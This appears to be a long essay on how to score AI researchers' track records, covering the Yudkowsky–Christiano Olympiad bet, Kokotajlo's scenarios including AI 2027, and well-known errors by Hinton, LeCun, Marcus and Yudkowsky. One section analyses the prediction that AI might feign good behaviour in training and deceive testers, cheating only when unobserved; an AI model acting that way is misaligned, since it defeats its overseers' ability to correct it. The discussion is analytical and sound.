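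Another commenter argued that what matters is how hard our values are to describe compared with other goals. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the AI's behaviour, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chances. If human values take 100 bits and some unwanted goal takes 80, the unwanted goal is favoured by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. A better understanding of the world might cut these lengths to 30 and 10 bits, which would make both goals much easier to describe but leave the odds unchanged. On this argument, GPT-4 is good news only if it made human values easier to point to than the alternatives, and its good answers alone don't show that. Barnett thought there was little evidence yet about how hard it is to make an AI adopt the right values.

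The meaning of "human values" also caused confusion. GPT-4 can report what people say they value, but Yudkowsky sometimes meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and an ordinary person's answers fall short of that. Barnett anticipated this objection and replied that Yudkowsky's standard was an ideal to hope for, not a condition of survival. He cited Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay, which says that current methods can't be expected to produce even an AI that merely refrains from killing everyone.

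A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted careless wording that had let people misread it. He restated it as a criticism of a belief he thinks was common on LessWrong around 2015, that people would give an AI a specific goal and it would pursue that goal literally, with disastrous results. He considers this worry misguided for language models, because they usually do what the user meant. The restatement is clearer about what AI does, but it attributes the belief to a forum rather than to particular people, so we can't use it to decide which researchers to defer to less.

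Some readers were annoyed that Yudkowsky and others kept explaining what the old essays had really meant. One argued that someone who read them in 2024 had a better idea of what they said than someone relying on memories of reading them in 2008. That seems right, and it applies to authors too. An author's later explanation is useful evidence of what they believed, but a scorer should give more weight to what readers could learn from the text before anyone knew the outcome. By that standard, the example of the mother in the burning building illustrates a failure to specify what we want, but it never implied that a superintelligence couldn't understand us.

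### Credit for predicting deception

Scoring requires the same care when early theorists seem to have been right. They warned that an AI with a long-term goal of its own might behave well during training so that its developers would not change the goal. Suppose researchers later find, in an experiment, that an AI model deceives its testers. Whether the theorists deserve credit depends on what their rivals would have expected.

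A sceptic could also have predicted some deception. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of lies, and developers may accidentally reward a model for answers that merely look good. If the probability of some deception is 90% on the theorists' view and 60% on the sceptic's, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A more specific result would separate the two views better, such as a model that cheats only when it believes nobody is training or testing it, and does so consistently in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. If the probability of that result is 50% on the theorists' view and 5% on the sceptic's, the ratio is 10. These figures are invented too, but they show why a theorist earns more credit for having described the pattern and its cause than for having warned that AI might deceive us.

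The theorists' claim was also about AI capable enough to plan ahead, and they did not say how capable that is. A theorist might therefore dismiss an honest model as too weak to count. But if honesty in a weak model would not have lowered their confidence, deception in the same model can't raise it. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory and would stay at 80% after seeing an honest model. To be consistent, they must also stay at 80% after seeing a deceptive one, because their present confidence has to equal the average of their possible later confidence levels, weighted by how likely each result is.

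## Scoring dated forecasts and stated probabilities

A prediction that AI will soon be good at mathematics is hard to refute. If a researcher instead gives an 8% chance that an AI will win a particular contest by 2025, readers know when to check, and they can use the probability to decide how much credit she should lose if an AI does win. They can also compare her with a rival who said 16%, even though both thought a win unlikely. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano gave a date and probabilities for one such event. The same year, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave dates, but no probabilities, for dozens of events.

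### The argument over AlphaGo

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of late 2021 arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect smooth progress had been surprised in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Christiano, who expects smooth progress, said that AlphaGo hadn't particularly surprised him. One reader summarized Christiano's complaint as saying that Yudkowsky should either name similar events that Christiano would get wrong or stop treating AlphaGo as a success for his own view.

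That September Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how big a jump it had been. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player gets as a head start. Christiano had a 2014 graph showing Go programs improving by about one stone a year. He first estimated that AlphaZero, a much stronger successor to AlphaGo, was five or six years ahead of this trend. Then he redid the estimate in Elo points, the rating scale chess players use. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate of roughly 200 points a year, that was sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted some years for faster hardware and for a flaw in the ratings, and later settled on ten.

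Yudkowsky worried that somebody had found a measure in hindsight that made the jump seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph was older than AlphaGo. That is a good answer about the graph, but his estimate still doubled during one conversation. Without forecasts from before the match, they could argue only about how surprised each of them should have been.

### Looking for a bet

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything. He expected Yudkowsky to overestimate how often steady trends break and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano instead write down his view of the next five years, so that he could get credit for being right even if nobody disagreed. Yudkowsky thought that he himself expected business as usual until a sudden end, while Christiano expected smooth growth all the way to the end. Both would therefore predict the near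 future by extending the same trends.

Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly found a disagreement to bet on when they discussed romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if they earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned towards the chatbots, but he worried that a loophole might decide the bet, because some company might earn the $10 billion by finding a restricted use for existing self-driving technology.

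Yudkowsky also listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on growth but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. In that case, he said, the loser would have to pay just before the end, based on somewhat arbitrary signs that it was near. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote that the two had looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

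### The Olympiad forecasts

The disagreement they found was about mathematics. The IMO Grand Challenge is to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that somebody would meet the challenge by 2025. He then noticed that the organisers wanted the program to be public before the first day of the contest. He thought this was a foolish obstacle and restated his forecast as more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

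Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, then gave an 8% probability that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that contest. He gave 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions. He defined the hardest problem by a rule that anyone could apply. It was number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. In either case, number 3 counted instead. Christiano published the forecasts and the rule in early 2022, and after emailing Yudkowsky he treated Yudkowsky's forecast for gold as a flat 16%.

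On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI had given it two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. Google announced its own gold within days. Both companies' AIs solved the first five problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, and failed on the sixth.

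| Version of the claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by an AI built before the contest, 2022–2025 | 8% | 16% | Happened |
| Hardest problem under the same conditions | 4% | No forecast | Did not happen |
| Technical capability for gold by the end of 2025 | Under 4% at first | Over 16% | Happened |
| Gold by a program already open to the public | No forecast | At least 16%, before he read the rule | Did not happen |

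A prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. The result would have been no under the original rules of the challenge. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted OpenAI as saying it did not plan to release a model with that level of ability for many months.

Yudkowsky's margin of victory also depends on which version is scored. In a note on the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that early in the conversation, before he looked at any problems, he had said under 4% for the end of 2025. Using that figure would give Yudkowsky a likelihood ratio of at least 16 / 4 = 4 instead of 2. Christiano's later figure is fairer, because by then he had worked out what they were betting on.

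Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem had already mattered in 2024. Google DeepMind announced that July that its systems had reached silver-medal standard and solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. Under the rule, however, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the systems had not solved problem 3. They had also taken up to three days on some problems. The silver medal did not count for anyone's forecast, because Christiano had said in advance that he would not count one. He had put the chance of a bronze or silver at perhaps 20%.

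Several commenters had questioned whether the two forecasts were consistent. One thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold, because the organisers don't choose problems to be hard for machines. Another, who had helped choose problems for a similar contest, argued the reverse. He thought a program built for the purpose might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the sixth problem. The 2025 results had this pattern, though they came from general-purpose language models.

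### What one bit is worth

Both men forecast the gold medal badly. Yudkowsky's 16% gets a Brier score of (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One commenter on Christiano's post had guessed 30%, which scores 0.49. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, so although Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano, he may not have scored better than most of them.

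The likelihood ratio is 16 / 8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. Had no AI won gold, it would have been 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano announced both amounts beforehand. Even if 16% was exactly right, we learn little from such a bet on average. Yudkowsky would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.05 bits, so he would need about twenty such bets to gain one bit. If he had said two thirds and Christiano one third, a win would still have gained him one bit, but the average gain would have been 0.33 bits, almost seven times as much. Christiano said he would have liked a position closer to 50–50.

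Christiano had originally written that a reader who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if Yudkowsky won the bet. A commenter thought this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote, explaining that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, while readers want to know whose general view of AI is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the gap between 8% and 16% came from their general views of AI, and a 90% chance that it came from guesswork, in which case either view would give 12%. The probability of a gold medal is then 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.124 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.116 on Christiano's. A gold medal would then favor Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about 1.07, close to the commenter's figure.

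Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he did not think it would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on getting machines to prove theorems and there was no trend to extend.

Some readers on Yudkowsky's side expected early on that he would win the bet. One wrote in 2024 that he seemed on track to win because a program had solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. After OpenAI's announcement, another wrote that the result seemed close to a win for him, even if it did not yet meet the terms.

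Someone who expects smooth progress can also cite the same announcement as evidence. Wei's full statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, orders the tests AI had mastered by the time a top human needs per problem: about 0.1 minutes, then 1, 10, and 100 for the Olympiad. That trend is very smooth, but Wei drew it afterwards, and Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about the Go stones. One commenter admitted that they had by then lost track of which worldviews had produced the disagreement.

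### A story with dates

*What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, is a story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote each year as a plausible continuation of the one before, and has said he was never confident that every detail would happen. Because he didn't give probabilities for the details, we can count how many came true but can't tell whether he was overconfident.

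He reviewed the story in an interview with the magazine editor Clara Collier, published as Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Some of the main predictions turned out as follows:

| Predicted for | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI revenue is high enough to recoup training costs | Right, in Collier's view |
| 2024 | A US–China battle over chip restrictions | Came in 2022 |
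| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda splits the internet into separate political camps | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers make AI run for longer before answering, instead of making it bigger | Broadly right |
| 2025 | Language models learn to act by training on games such as Diplomacy | Agents came, but by another route |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Too low, according to Kokotajlo |

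The prediction about longer running times impressed Collier most. Kokotajlo expected developers to organise AI systems into "bureaucracies", in which several copies write notes, call on one another and check each other's work. People now call these agent frameworks. He said he had simply asked what the obvious next step was, and got somewhat lucky with the exact years.

His verdict on propaganda was less definite. He said he was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing. A reader of the interview argued that he had been right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems shape opinion in less visible ways. Few predictions about influence could fail if read that generously. But Kokotajlo had described conservatives and liberals moving to entirely separate technology, and that did not happen.

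The fullest grading by someone else is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) by Spicer, who was trying to automate this kind of scoring. He used Arb's scales for correctness and difficulty and covered the years up to 2024:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

After correction, Spicer's scoring shows that 54% of Kokotajlo's predictions were right, with the share falling from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The bottom row of Spicer's table mistakenly had 8 and 6 in the last two columns, and the commenter who spotted the error then got the overall total wrong. Spicer found the results impressive for a story that Kokotajlo never offered as a list of forecasts. Every prediction he marked wrong was at least speculative on the difficulty scale, so Kokotajlo had not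 missed anything easy. Among the best hits was the size of the largest training run of 2024, which Kokotajlo put at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A commenter pointed to a model from that year trained with 3 × 10²⁵.

Spicer spent only about an hour on the scoring, though, mostly followed his intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. When he had OpenAI's o3-mini score the 2022 and 2023 predictions without web access, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model also scored a prediction for 2030, which could not yet be checked.

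Spicer compared Kokotajlo's average correctness of 1.43 with Asimov's 0.82, but warned that Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. The better comparison would be with other people who followed AI closely in 2021. Collier thought few of them were saying similar things. One reader of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's later scenario, wondered whether the best-informed circles of 2021 would have found the earlier story a somewhat boring default. If so, Kokotajlo would still deserve credit for being right, but readers would have less reason to prefer him to the rest of his circle.

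### Using the story as a credential

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, tells a similar story. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and by the end of the year is superintelligent and able to take control from humanity. One of the co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, described Kokotajlo's 2021 story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote, "He got it all right", then added that this was not literally true and listed exceptions.

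A newcomer who remembered only the first sentence would think the record much better than Spicer found it, and would be hearing about it from someone with a stake in the new scenario. The record is good enough without overstatement, since most people who made forecasts in 2021 have nothing comparable to show.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the earlier success should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, parts of which she finds implausible. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he said. *AI 2027* covers less time than the 2021 scenario, which makes it easier to get right, but it also covers more technological change. The 2021 scenario went from programs that predict text to agents, while *AI 2027* continues through several more transitions to an intelligence explosion.

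### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions with events. It calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. *AI 2027* has the rapid takeoff begin roughly 21 months after publication. At the slower pace this becomes about 32 months (21 / 0.65), which moves the start to the end of 2027. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

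Individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Respondents to AI Digest's survey about 2025 also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% for the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, a larger error than *AI 2027* made on OpenAI's revenue.

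Even when forecasts include dates and numbers, the overall grade depends on how graders average the results. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions were about computing power. Across all fifteen, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and used the less flattering result of 58–66% as their headline figure.

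Another choice was which forecast of METR's time horizon to score. The time horizon is the length of programming task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, it was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. The first figure is the better test of the model, but the second is fairer for judging what the forecasters told the public, because readers saw the graph.

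The written predictions took more judgement to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked most of them "seems correct" or something similar, though they admitted that one passage had already been true when they published it. They had predicted that no AI in ordinary use would misbehave as badly as some chatbots had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They left open whether this incident counted, because *AI 2027* had excluded incidents that users deliberately provoke. They also wrote that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, while the prediction had been three to nine months. A reader asked how they could grade this without saying which company was in the lead.

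In spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo's team expected. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put overall progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Automated Coder is their name for the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. AI would reach it in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. After the new grade, Kokotajlo moved his forecast forward by only one month.

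The list of predictions had changed, so the rise from 65% doesn't simply measure faster progress. Lifland and colleagues removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been accurate. They also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company because they had too little data. They judged the written predictions for early 2026 very accurate but those for the middle of the year more of a miss, because China's government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects.

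### Marking one's own work

The largest forecasting error in the August grading was about public attention to AI. The team had chosen a survey in advance to measure it, and the survey showed no increase. They felt that people were talking about AI much more, and wondered whether they should have picked another measure. A reader replied that their impression came from the sort of people who get excited about AI, and that he trusted the survey more than he trusted them. One team member conceded that people with no other information should trust the survey more. But he added that public attention doesn't make AI advance faster, so perhaps they should have left this prediction out of the grading, and the reader accepted that.

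Whether to drop the survey prediction depends on what the grade is for. Someone estimating when AI will automate programming can reasonably ignore a survey of public attention, but the miss should count for anyone deciding how far to defer to Kokotajlo and Lifland, because they chose to make the prediction. The team grades *AI 2027* mainly to adjust its own forecasts, and its method suits that purpose. The method sets no pace below which the scenario would count as refuted, so 65% and 90% of the predicted pace both count as roughly on track.

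Comparing events with the pace of *AI 2027* also doesn't score its authors' beliefs. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a member of the team replied that their median dates by then ranged from about 2028 to 2033. Lifland has since said that his median for an AI that outperforms human programmers was 2030 at the time the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028. He may therefore have expected slower progress than the scenario describes. To score him, we would need the probabilities he gave to particular dates at the time.

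Outsiders have also checked some forecasts. *AI 2027* set a target on OSWorld, a test of how well an AI uses a computer, but developers have since replaced the test with a corrected version. *Checking in on AI-2027* argues that the new version is about as hard and compares scores on it with the old target. But one AI's score rose from 28% to 36% between the versions while another's fell from 38% to 31%, so any such comparison is rough. An assessment of the scenario on the blog Second Thoughts drew on the *AI 2027* team's own grades, and a member of the team had to explain in the comments that a figure of 80% for revenue was an average of revenue and company valuations. An outsider who starts from the team's grades has little chance of catching its mistakes.

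Forecasters know things about their predictions that outsiders don't, and they can grade themselves honestly. Their verdicts are most convincing when they go against the forecaster, as when Christiano confirmed that he had lost. In other cases, it helps to limit their discretion in grading. The State of AI Report never edits a prediction's wording after publication, and it prints a reason beside each verdict. It still warns readers to be suspicious of its partial successes. Of its ten forecasts from 2025, it marked two right, five partly right and three wrong, a hit rate of 20% or 70% depending on whether the partly right forecasts count as hits.

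Readers would learn more from stated probabilities than from a hit rate. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task in each of five categories by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If the forecaster is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Ten forecasts are too few to prove much, but readers can see in advance what good and bad results would look like.

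None of these methods can yet score the part of *AI 2027* that worries people most. A commenter on the February grading noted that revenue and benchmark scores could be checked rigorously, but that nobody can grade a claim that an AI is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

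## Discounting a researcher for a well-known error

Few readers will work through a scorecard before deciding whom to believe. It is easier to remember a researcher's one famous mistake and discount whatever they say next. Critics choose these mistakes because they look bad, so the mistakes are weak evidence of how often a researcher is wrong. A mistake can still show how someone reasons, and bad reasoning habits may carry over to other subjects. Hinton, LeCun, Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about AI, and each has made a mistake that opponents like to cite.

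### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton helped invent deep learning, won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and now warns that AI could wipe out humanity. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him at a 2016 conference, Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

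People who repeat Hinton's prediction often leave out its longer deadline of ten years. The LessWrong post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* treats the prediction as testable until November 2026, so that deadline had still not passed in early October 2026.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad, because radiologists are still in short supply and a hospital that had followed it would now be worse off. Fortune (2026) cites a study that found about 12% more practising radiologists in 2022 than in 2010. Half of that period came before Hinton spoke, but the profession didn't collapse. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

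The prediction is harder to score. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that AI is now used in nearly every part of radiology. Knowable Magazine describes radiologists checking an AI's mostly correct decisions for rare mistakes. But neither wide use nor employment figures can show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he considered himself wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. His explanation fits the words "do better than radiologists", but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading scans is nearly the whole job.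 A reader of the LessWrong post objected that radiologists mostly perform image-guided procedures, which are much harder to automate. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition but apparently much less about radiologists' daily work.

Other experts didn't correct Hinton. Gans remembers no pushback from Richard Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers who were also on stage, and according to The Decoder, a video shows Sutton nodding. The argument seemed compelling to Gans at the time, since deep learning had just had its first great successes with images. If Hinton's peers shared his view, his mistake is a poor reason to trust them over him, though it is a better reason to be wary whenever AI researchers predict what will happen to other professions.

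Several people have used the episode against Hinton or against alarm about AI in general. Byju, a radiology resident, wrote in The New Republic that some of his peers still share Hinton's view of their prospects. Radiology Business' *Radiology resident thumbs nose at Nobel Prize winner* quotes him as calling the 2016 predictions "hyperbolic" and saying that they miss how AI will change radiologists' jobs, though he granted that Hinton was not "entirely wrong" about AI's promise. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, tells the story to argue that AI automates tasks without abolishing the jobs that include them. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called fears of mass unemployment and of human extinction absurd.

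Radiology is relevant to the fear of unemployment but has very little bearing on extinction, because the reasons hospitals still need radiologists have nothing to do with whether people could control an AI much smarter than themselves. Huang also has a financial interest in the matter. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he can sell more chips if AI grows and faces few restrictions, though it quotes a business professor who believes his optimism is sincere.

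### LeCun on what text can teach

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but is far less worried about AI than either of them. He has long argued that language models lack something basic. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying we are "never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

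His argument compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerve at roughly one megabyte per second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 1,000,000 bytes ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes

He rounds this up to 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. By this count, a small child has taken in as much data as one of these models, nearly all of it from the physical world. But a count of bytes is a crude measure of what there is to learn, because one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. People born blind also grow up just as intelligent without any of this data.

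The claim is also hard to test, because developers now train leading models on images and by trial and error as well as on text. If one of these models reaches human-level intelligence, LeCun can say that text alone wasn't enough. If none does, his critics can say that text might have been enough with more computing power.

Another of LeCun's arguments is more open to criticism. In *Any insider takes on Yann LeCun's push against current architectures?*, vessenes summarises it as the claim that because a language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, its errors build up uncontrollably and nobody can ever fix its false statements. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance of a sound answer is 0.999ⁿ for n tokens, which is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

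This calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. A language model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, which it could hardly have done if errors piled up as the formula implies, so a model must be able to notice and correct some of its errors. By 2026 AI agents were also doing long programming tasks. Models still make things up, so LeCun may be right that the problem will never go away completely, but he was wrong if he thought it would prevent long chains of correct reasoning.

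LeCun foresaw the value of having AI learn by predicting missing parts of its data, which he had advocated for years, but he says in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he hadn't expected the approach to succeed mainly with language. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, and says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

His other doubts concern the physical world. The Decoder quotes him complaining that no robot can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, and Quartz reports his view that current systems can't plan ahead because they don't understand physical cause and effect. An Olympiad medal doesn't rebut the complaint about robots, but that complaint would matter less to someone worried about an AI that does its damage through computers.

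### Marcus and the wall

Marcus opened his 2022 essay in Nautilus magazine, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, with Hinton's remark about radiologists, and observed that AI had not replaced a single one. Many readers have since treated the essay's title as a similar mistake. OpenAI released GPT-4 about a year after the essay, and one of Marcus's readers pointed out that it was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus says that Altman, LeCun and Elon Musk have all ridiculed the essay.

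The text is more careful than the title. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns. He called the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size and data, mere observations that might not hold forever. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra. His evidence included a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a system built on symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

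| Claim in 2022 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Scaling may already be near diminishing returns | Wrong, or at least too early, given GPT-4 |
| Deep learning alone struggles even with arithmetic | Out of date, given the 2025 Olympiad result |
| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | Partly right, since models still state falsehoods fluently |
| AI will very likely need symbols too | Largely right, if running computer code counts |

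Marcus defended the essay in early 2025 in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He counted one more huge advance since 2022 and said he had taken no position on how many there would be. He noted that developers had since turned to letting models work for longer before answering, and took this as proof that adding data and computing power was not enough. He conceded that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports.

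By May 2026 he was conceding less. Marcus (2026) wrote that the essay's substance was "100% correct" and that it had argued only that pure scaling would not lead to AGI. He said coding agents such as Claude Code, which use ordinary programs to run the code they write, were the kind of hybrid he had called for. Later that month he called the trend "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

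Marcus has a better case on hybrids than his critics usually allow. The 2022 essay defines symbol manipulation broadly enough to include running a computer program, and it already counts DeepMind's AlphaGo as a hybrid because it searches through possible moves, so Marcus didn't stretch the term afterwards. But a definition this broad makes the prediction easy to fulfil, because AI systems run on computers and their developers will let them use software. The description "100% correct" also leaves out the sentence about scaling limits, which gave the essay its title.

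Marcus and Hinton both defend themselves by saying that people remember a sweeping claim when they had meant a narrower one. The text of Marcus's essay supports him on most points, but Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists went well beyond image analysis. Hinton has, however, said plainly that he got something wrong.

### Yudkowsky on zombies, boxes and pigs

In August 2023 the blogger omnizoid published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. Omnizoid had once admired Yudkowsky but had come to think him unreasonable on almost every subject omnizoid knew anything about. He concluded that Yudkowsky's opinion on an unfamiliar subject provides almost no evidence about it. The post is about philosophy, and omnizoid says that AI is outside his expertise.

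His clearest example is about zombies, which in philosophy are imagined beings that match a person atom for atom but have no experiences. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, experience must be something beyond the physical world. Yudkowsky called this position epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects. He then attacked that view by asking how our talk about experience could be accurate if experience does nothing to cause it.

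David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, replied under Yudkowsky's essay that he accepts the possibility of zombies but does not accept epiphenomenalism. Omnizoid explains how these positions could be consistent, using the example of a ghost who can make planets vanish by wishing. A world without the ghost could be physically identical if the same planets vanished at the same times for another reason. Similarly, experience could have effects in our world even if a physically identical world without experience is possible.

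Yudkowsky told Chalmers that each claim logically implies the other. When omnizoid's post appeared, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought philosophers openly drew this conclusion, only that they were confused about what the thought experiment shows. But his essay says that "the standard term for this position" is epiphenomenalism, so omnizoid is right that it misdescribed Yudkowsky's opponents. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed, but called the mistake subtle because many philosophers believe that zombies imply epiphenomenalism given a few plausible assumptions.

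The second example is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Soares. Suppose box B always holds $1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1 million in box A if she expects you to take only box A, and nothing if she expects you to take both. People who take only box A get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theory still implies that you should take both, because the money is already in place and your choice can't change it. Functional decision theory implies that you should take only box A, because the predictor's forecast and your choice both depend on how you make decisions.

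Omnizoid objects that Yudkowsky's theory has absurd implications in other cases. In one, which he takes from the philosopher William MacAskill, you can pay $100 for an empty box or take a free box that you know contains a bomb. An almost perfect predictor planted the bomb because she expected you to pay. Under the theory, you should take the free box, since people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. The theory's defenders reply that a good rule for choosing can have terrible results in a case that almost never arises.

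This is still disputed, so omnizoid can't fairly count it as an error. He says about three quarters of decision theorists would take both boxes, which leaves a large minority who wouldn't. The commenter with the doctorate added that Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the critics omnizoid quotes, had thought the paper on the theory might be publishable after revision. The commenter also said that Soares had since co-written a defence of the theory in a leading philosophy journal.

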